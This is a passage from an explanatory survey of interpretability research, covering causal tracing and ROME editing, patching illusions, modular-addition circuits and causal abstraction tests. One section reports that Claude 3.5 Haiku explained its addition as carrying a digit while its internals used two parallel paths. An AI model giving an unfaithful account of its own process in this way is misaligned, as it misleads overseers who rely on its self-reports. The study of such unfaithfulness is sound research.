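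The effect of an activation is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring it in the last layers at the final token also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from those activations.

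The effect in the middle of the network seemed to come from the MLPs. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered as much as 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored the stream at that token while holding the later MLPs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then did almost nothing, while the effect of restoring higher layers barely changed. Holding attention outputs at their noisy values did not produce this pattern. The early layers' contribution therefore seems to reach the output through the middle MLPs.

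From this they inferred that the middle MLPs receive a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in the high layers copies the result to the final token. They conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well.

The evidence for this was already weaker than it looked. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping words and showed that the peak depends largely on the use of noise. Denoising can also overstate the importance of a late component. A vector can bring the answer back even if it comes from a layer whose weights do not hold the fact.

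### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by writing false facts into the model. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix, W, to return to the width of the residual stream. They treated W as a memory that maps keys to values. The longer vector for "Space Needle" is a key k, and Wk is the value that the MLP adds to the stream. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris", and then replaces W with

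W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes how keys vary over ordinary text, and including it keeps the change small for the keys of other subjects.

The edits worked well. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer both before and after the edit.

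Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Causal tracing had pointed to the same region, so Meng and colleagues took the match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Where a fact is carried and where it can be changed

That comparison used averages. Tracing and editing could both peak in the middle layers on average even if, for any particular fact, the tracing result gave no clue about where to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared them fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and then used ROME to write in a false answer at each of those layers. They scored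 an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

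Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores the tracing effect and the choice of layer could explain. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, the choice of layer alone 94.7%, and the two together 94.8%. Once a researcher knows which layer she is editing, knowing how strongly the fact traces to that layer barely improves her prediction of whether the edit will succeed.

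One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning limited to one layer or five, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more to explain, yet the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added nearly that much when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task with no practical use that they had designed to resemble causal tracing.

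The high scores also weaken the original argument. Many of the 652 facts traced most strongly to layers outside the range that editing methods normally change, but edits inside the range still worked. If an edit succeeds at almost every layer, its success at the traced layer doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing finds where a running model carries information about the fact, while editing tests where a change to the weights will alter the model's output. They hypothesise that these places can differ because the residual stream is a sum. Under this hypothesis, if the middle layers add information that favours "Seattle", an edit to an earlier or later layer can add something that favours "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh it. They find this a little surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

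*Does Localization Inform Editing?* does not dismiss causal tracing. Tracing identified the subject's last token as important, and the editing method ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. The paper's results come from GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on short English statements of fact, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

### A patch that opens an unused route

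Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, offer a more detailed explanation of how an edit can work in a layer that does not hold the fact. It begins with a problem in a finer kind of patching. Instead of replacing a whole activation, a researcher can replace only its component along one direction v. If b is the activation in the current run and a is the one from the other run, the patched activation is

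b + (a·v − b·v)v

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the later layers respond only to the second. The activation is (1, 0) on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) on a prompt about the Colosseum, so only the first number distinguishes the landmarks. Makelov and colleagues call the second number's direction dormant because the number could affect the answer but is always 0. Patching either number alone from one prompt into the other does not change the answer.

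Suppose the researcher now patches the Colosseum run along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have components 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1). The second number has gone from 0 to 1, a value that neither prompt produces. If that value favours "Paris", the model changes its answer because the patch has used the difference in the first number, which does not affect the answer, to activate a route that the model does not use for this task. The researcher will wrongly think she has found the direction that represents the landmark.

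Distributed alignment search (DAS) can easily find such diagonals. It adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired output, regardless of how the patch produces it. MLPs also have many ignored directions. In GPT-2 small, W turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it must ignore at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction that carries the signal about which name came first, searching both in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after it. Each score is the percentage by which a patch lowered the logit difference, so at 100% the model no longer favours the right name over the other.

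| What they replaced | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches reverse the model's preference on average. (Every direction there affects at least one later component, so the "ignored part" is what the three name mover heads cannot read.) In the MLP, patching the single direction has a sizeable effect, but most of it comes from the part that W ignores, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. Overfitting is an unlikely cause because these tests used names and sentence templates that DAS had not trained on. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

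They then connected this to ROME, showing that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit changed the MLP's output in nearly the same way as an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on W's output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. A ROME edit can therefore alter the model as intended by activating a dormant route, so its success does not show that the layer stored the fact.

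### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Researchers who had developed DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that such directions are a normal part of how a network represents information. Activations vary from input to input, and some of that variation will fall in directions that the next layer ignores. A genuine representation will usually have an ignored part too, so finding one does not prove that the representation is an illusion.

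Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network built by Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. Both groups agree that the third number carries the signal. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output and patched along what was left. The output rose only to 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that both groups accept.

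This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the vector spans, which requires scaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that scaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The scaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patched hidden numbers are (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. The illusory direction therefore passes the scaled test as well. The network has one output, so it responds to only one direction, and removing the ignored part of either vector leaves only that direction. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test is sound. In GPT-2 small, W responds to hundreds of directions, and the test can distinguish between them.

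Two other criticisms are stronger. Although the logit difference fell by 46.7%, the model preferred the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues reply in their paper that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on facts in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained that way may only produce the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

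The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search for the position signal, patching changed the answer as predicted 70% of the time in the residual stream at layer 8 and 4% of the time in the MLP. They disagree about what to call the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch could be altering only one of them. They also admit that they have no definition of a true explanation that would exclude this. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components. The experiment with random weights seems the best reason to side with them, because finding a direction that works just as well in an MLP that has learned nothing can't show what a trained MLP has learned.

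### Patched activations outside the normal range

In the two-dimensional example, the patched activation (0, 1) was unlike any that either prompt produced. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is common. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that the same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three popular methods, including DAS, and each produced activations further from the natural distribution than natural activations are from each other. Copying a whole activation from another run avoids this problem at the patched point, although later layers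 may still receive a combination that never occurs naturally.

Leaving the normal range is harmless, at least for claims about the output, if the difference lies in directions that don't affect later layers. It becomes a problem when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In one of their small networks, they shift an input of class B by the average difference between classes A and B. The network then classifies it as A, which seems to confirm that the shift captures what separates the classes. But for one of the two class B inputs, this result comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. When they move the patched activation back among the natural activations of class A, the unit becomes inactive again and the network no longer outputs A.

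A patch can also look harmless in every context tested but change the behaviour in another. In an extended version of the network, a patched activation gives the expected answer until a separate context variable passes 0.75, and then the output switches to a third class. With natural activations, the variable would have to reach 1 to cause the switch. Checking every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their patched activations fall outside the normal range and to repeat the patches in varied contexts.

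Grant and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the problem when training methods such as DAS. If a patched activation is supposed to mean "first name Mary, second name John", it should resemble the natural activations with that meaning. They average those natural activations and add a penalty for the patched activation's distance from the average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, the directions found this way also worked better on classes not used in training. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and that keeping activations closer to the normal range makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

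Other researchers have started to include such checks in their work, with mixed results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far each patched activation lies from the mean of the natural ones, scaled by their normal variation (the Mahalanobis distance). It flags distances above 2. That threshold suits a single number, but an ordinary activation vector with several hundred entries typically lies at a distance of about the square root of the number of entries, so the rule as stated would flag nearly everything. The library then labels a flagged patch harmful if it has a large effect, though a large effect can also be genuine.

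*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3, a Google model, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the unpatched ones. This is weak evidence that patching did not cause general disruption, because nearly all natural activations at the same position were more than 0.997 similar to each other. The paper's better argument is that patches moved the activations about equally far at every position but changed the behaviour at only one. General disruption should have changed it at the other positions too. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends a similar control, which is to patch in unrelated states and check whether the output also changes.

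### What a patching effect licenses

If restoring an activation brings back the right answer, a researcher can say that:

- setting this activation to this value changes the output by the measured amount, on the prompts and with the corruption she used;
- the saved activation held enough information to bring the answer back in that setting, if she replaced the whole of it.

From this result alone, she cannot say that:

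- the layer's weights store the fact, since earlier layers may have supplied the information;
- this is the best layer to edit, which she can learn only by editing there and elsewhere;
- the model uses a patched direction on ordinary inputs, for which she should at least remove the ignored part and also patch the whole component;
- the patch will have the same effect in contexts she has not tried.

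## Adding two numbers: a mechanism people would not use

The causal evidence is much stronger for addition in a small transformer than for factual recall, because researchers have traced nearly the whole computation from the inputs to the logits. They found that the model adds two numbers by a method hardly anybody would choose.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means that counting starts again at 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12, so 100 + 30 gives 130 − 113 = 17. Each number is a single token, and nothing in the input tells the network that 30 comes after 29. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the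 data it got nearly all the unseen pairs right. (Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.)

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with identities from school trigonometry:

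cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The model then adds cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit of each possible answer c. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 44.6°. In the sum 100 + 30, leaving out full turns, 100 lies at 140.2° and 30 at 258.1°. The first identity gives (−0.768)(−0.207) − (0.640)(−0.978) ≈ 0.79, which is also the cosine of 38.2°, the angle of 17.

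One frequency is not enough in practice, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 and the right answer 17 scores 1. The network therefore uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all have equal weight, the five cosines add up to 5 for 17, the only answer at which they all peak. For 25 they are 1.00, −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, which add up to 1.40, and for 18 the total is −1.97.

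Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring the loss, a score for the network's error. Under the account, the MLP's output matters only along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
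| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions raises the network's loss above about 4.7, the loss it would have if it gave every answer the same probability. Removing what the account leaves out slightly improves the network. The circuit for Mary and John did much worse when Wang and colleagues tested its completeness.

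Nanda and colleagues also used this account to trace how the rotation method developed during training. They went back through the training run and measured the loss using the five frequencies alone. It began to fall after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the network did well on unseen pairs. The method had been developing while test scores were still poor, and the scores improved suddenly when training removed the memorised answers.

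### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found the rotation method, which they call the clock, in only some of them. The clock method multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which a transformer can do using attention. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the network learned a different method, which they call the pizza.

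Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The pizza method averages the two points to get their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 1, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 all come to 1 o'clock, and the midpoints of these three pairs lie on one straight line through the centre. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which MLP neurons can compute easily. The method fails when the two points are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre, where all the lines cross. It therefore cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the sums differ.

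The formulas for the logit of c at one frequency show the same weakness:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula explained 75%. The reduced network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain distances between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

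Both networks are always right when left intact, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use, and found that this produced a sharp switch between the two methods, with some networks possibly combining them. Many networks seemed to use neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular representations, and with two to four layers the proportion was between 6% and 12%. The criterion for a circle was strict, so these figures may exclude networks with nearly circular representations. But some of the others represented numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

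### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A network trained only to add modulo a prime number might be a poor guide to a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the parts of a model contribute to one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them.

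A single neuron often does several unrelated jobs, so the researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs. It imitates their output using features, artificial neurons of which only a few are active at a time. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million of them. A person labels a feature by reading texts in which it is active. For a given prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the real model. They also add error terms to cover whatever the substitute gets wrong. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones:

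contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The features are the nodes of the graph and the contributions are its edges. An algorithm deletes nodes and edges with little influence on the answer, and the researchers group similar features by hand. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku until somebody tests it on Haiku itself. It also can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another.

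On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" lead to one for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of intermediate precision.

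Features such as "6 plus 9" resemble entries in a table that the model has memorised. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step before it can represent the sum. A feature receives one input from each number and switches on when the total of the two inputs is above a threshold. Suppose one feature is to detect every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for those two pairs have the same combined total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two pairs are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature would also switch on for a pair that adds up to 4 or 6.

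Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features in Haiku to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number disabled the digit path and left the size path mostly intact, and suppressing those for the approximate sizes did the reverse. When they suppressed the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

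These results are better evidence that the two paths are separate than they are for any exact account of the digits. A feature is never negative in an ordinary run, so Grant and colleagues' warnings about activations outside the normal range apply here. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed during the interventions, which hides any effect that would have passed through a change in attention.

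Texts that do not look like arithmetic provide more convincing evidence for the label, because it came from simple sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6.

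### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Their graph for the answer in this longer conversation showed the same features working in parallel as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process that gave it no ability to report its method.

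This is an unusually clear case of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Most readers would prefer the carrying explanation to the account with two paths, because they learned to add that way at school. It also predicts the right answer, so checking sums would not show that it is unfaithful. The two explanations predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas a fault in the digit path should give a number roughly the right size with the wrong last digit, as it did when the model answered 98. Still, this is one question about one sum, and a graph that omits much of the computation cannot rule out a carrying step somewhere else.

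Addition was also one of the cases where the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. That fraction is their own impression, not a measurement of what other readers understood.

### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Two other groups studied addition in open models and reached conclusions that sound incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) claim in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models use a form of the clock. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) claim in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models use no single algorithm. Both groups examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement.

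Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number a by nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of a at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the period of 10 gives the last digit. The cosine and sine at each period trace a circle, and plotting a against one of these circles produces a helix. To test this description, they patched it into a GPT-J run on a different sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the real activation. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

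They say that attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the final token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into logits. They suspect that the MLPs combine the helices using trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation, and they say that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it either. The main evidence for the clock is therefore the helix for the sum, which another method might also produce.

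Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late MLPs of Meta's Llama3-8B were enough for the model to do arithmetic correctly. One of these neurons is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each slightly raise the logit of 158. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. It required an overlap of only 60% between the prompts that activated the neuron and those that fitted the rule, so many of the matches may be loose. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorised answers or a robust algorithm.

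The two accounts mostly describe different levels. The helix is a claim about how the model stores numbers, and the heuristics are a claim about what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that reads the part of the helix with period 10 will be active for sums with a certain last digit, and somebody looking only at the neuron would call that a heuristic. Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with the heuristics and complement the helix. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an earlier study of language models that suggests a link between the levels. In that study, slow waves gave the approximate size of a sum and fast waves gave its remainders, much like the division between the two paths in Haiku.

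Some disagreement remains. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku for sums that begin with certain digits, and waves do not describe these. It is also unclear whether the whole process should be called an algorithm. GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100 right, so if it uses the clock, it does so unreliably. Either noise or a collection of rules with gaps could explain the errors. A list of the sums on which each account predicts a mistake would help settle the question.

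Later work suggests that the mechanism is used for more than plain sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month five months after October, the model first adds 10 and 5 in base 10, using waves, and then converts 15 into March, rather than going round a circle of twelve as the small networks do. The paper isolated 28 neurons that take part in the addition, though only in this one model.

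### Models that do carry

Transformers can learn the method people learn at school. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained to multiply four-digit numbers developed an explicit representation of the carry when the problems were suitably formatted. The paper argues that this is consistent with the heuristics in large language models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically. GPT-J and Llama also read a number such as 36 as one token, so they don't receive separate digits to add column by column.

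Something like a carry also appears in language models when the sums are longer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that, in sums of several numbers, activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write and split within each cluster by the incoming carry. *Close enough?* cites work on ten-digit sums that attributes off-by-one answers to noise in a carry signal. Haiku's statement that it carried the 1 might therefore be roughly true of another model, or of Haiku on a longer sum. The statement would read the same whether or not it was true, so it can only be checked by examining the model's internals.

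### Three meanings of "not understandable"

When people say that a network's mechanism is not understandable, they may mean that it is unfamiliar, that it is too large to hold in mind, or that it corresponds to no human concept. The addition examples show that these are separate problems.

The rotation method is unfamiliar, but people can understand it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the version that Nanda and colleagues found "completely understandable", and Zhong and colleagues call the pizza method less intuitive but comprehensible. Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can learn either, just as chess grandmasters have learned concepts from a chess program. A method can also look hard to understand because researchers analyse it with unsuitable mathematics. Earlier analyses of multiplication modulo a prime found that networks used nearly every frequency, so the method seemed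 far less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these analyses used the frequencies suited to addition, and that only a few frequencies matter when the analysis uses those suited to multiplication.

The method it describes uses powers to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents multiplies them and gives 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 is 12 and 12 − 7 is 5. The network can add the exponents on a circle as before.

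Size is a different obstacle, and teaching does not remove it. Each link in an attribution graph may be easy to read, but a short prompt can produce millions of them. After the usual pruning, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, which Ameisen and colleagues say is too much to interpret all at once. Further pruning makes the graph easier to read and less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, they scored how much of the input to the important nodes came from features rather than error terms:

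| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagram of 36 + 59 is simpler still, because the researchers grouped features by hand and left out parts they considered uninteresting, such as those that recognise a maths problem. A reader therefore understands a summary and has to trust the researchers who made it.

The most serious possibility is that a component matters to the output but matches no concept that people have or could form. Studies of addition have found candidates but no confirmed case. The candidates include the error terms in the attribution graphs, the 9% of important neurons that fitted none of the rules of Nikankin and colleagues, and the networks whose numbers do not form a circle. Any of these might prove merely unfamiliar, as multiplication did once somebody analysed it with the right frequencies. Failing to find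 a concept does not prove that none exists, so researchers have no clear point at which to stop looking and may be tempted to settle for a label that almost fits. Lindsey and colleagues call their own short labels very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail.

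## Untrained networks that pass causal tests

Many researchers use causal abstraction to test whether an explanation of a network is wrong. They write down an algorithm, make matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and check that the outputs agree. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that language models with random weights can pass such a test perfectly. How much this weakens the test as evidence depends on how researchers match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations.

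### Matching an algorithm to a network

A common example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs. One algorithm for this computes two intermediate variables, P and Q. P is 1 if the objects in the first pair differ and 0 if they match, and Q is defined the same way for the second pair. The algorithm answers yes if P and Q are equal.

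A network could give the right answers without computing P or Q. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if somebody can translate the network's activations into values of P, Q and the answer, in such a way that changing P or Q has the same effect on both sides. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state this as an equation. In slightly different notation, with N for the network and A for the algorithm, it is

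τ(run of N under i) = run of A under ω(i)

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω translates it into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. A researcher should get the same result whether she intervenes on the network and then translates its state, or translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm under it. The equation must hold for every permitted intervention and also when she changes nothing, so the network and the algorithm have to agree on ordinary inputs.

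In practice, researchers set each variable only to values it takes on some other input. Suppose one neuron holds P and another holds Q. On input 1, the first pair matches and the second differs, so P = 0, Q = 1 and the answer is no. On input 2, P = 1 and Q = 0. If P is given its value from input 2 during the run on input 1, both variables are 1 and the algorithm answers yes. The researcher then copies the P neuron's value from the network's run on input 2 into its run on input 1 and checks whether the network also answers yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task.

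### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neuron. Suppose the first neuron holds P − Q and the second holds P + Q, so the activations are (−1, 1) on input 1 and (1, 1) on input 2. The algorithm still predicts yes when P comes from input 2.

| Copied from input 2 into the run on input 1 | Neurons after the patch | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (1, 1) | No |
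| Second neuron | (−1, 1) | No |
| P, after translation | (0, 2) | Yes |

For the last row, the researcher calculates P as half the sum of the two neurons' values, and Q as half the difference, subtracting the first from the second. She replaces P, keeps Q, and converts the pair back to neuron values. Apart from a change of scale, converting the neuron values to P and Q is a rotation by 45 degrees.

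Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used to find single directions, can also learn a full translation like this one. It uses an alignment map φ, which rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers of the same length and can be reversed without loss. (The name has nothing to do with aligning AI to human aims.) The researcher assigns one block of the new list to each variable and usually leaves some of it unused. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations on the two inputs, the patched activation is

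h* = φ⁻¹(P block of φ(h₂), all other blocks of φ(h₁))

Gradient descent adjusts φ, with the network's weights fixed, until the network's answers after patching match the algorithm's. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on held-out trials.

DAS originally allowed only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues report that these were enough to match a trained network to the algorithm with P and Q, although a search over groups of neurons had failed. But DAS still compares only final answers, so a map can score well without finding a stored value of P.

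### How a map can do the algorithm's work

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small circuit. It stores P, but it computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, stores that too, and copies it to the output. No part of the circuit stores Q. A non-linear map can still reconstruct Q from the two stored values, because the answer is "yes" only when Q equals P.

On input 1 the circuit stores P = 0 and the answer "no". The map translates these into P = 0 and Q = 1, and the researcher replaces P with the 1 from input 2. To translate P = 1 and Q = 1 back into the circuit's own variables, the map compares P with Q and sets the stored answer to "yes". The circuit only copies this answer to the output, but the output matches the algorithm's prediction, and the circuit will pass every other trial of this kind in the same way.

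Sutter and colleagues prove that a map can always do something like this if nothing restricts its form. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets the following conditions, there is an alignment map under which the network passes every interchange trial:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
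- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the later layers give it.
- The network is large enough to assign a neuron to each variable in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The paper also proves that a random transformer satisfies the second condition with probability 1 if rounding is ignored. The third condition can fail in principle, because some language models have tokens that can never be the most probable output. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that such tokens are rare.

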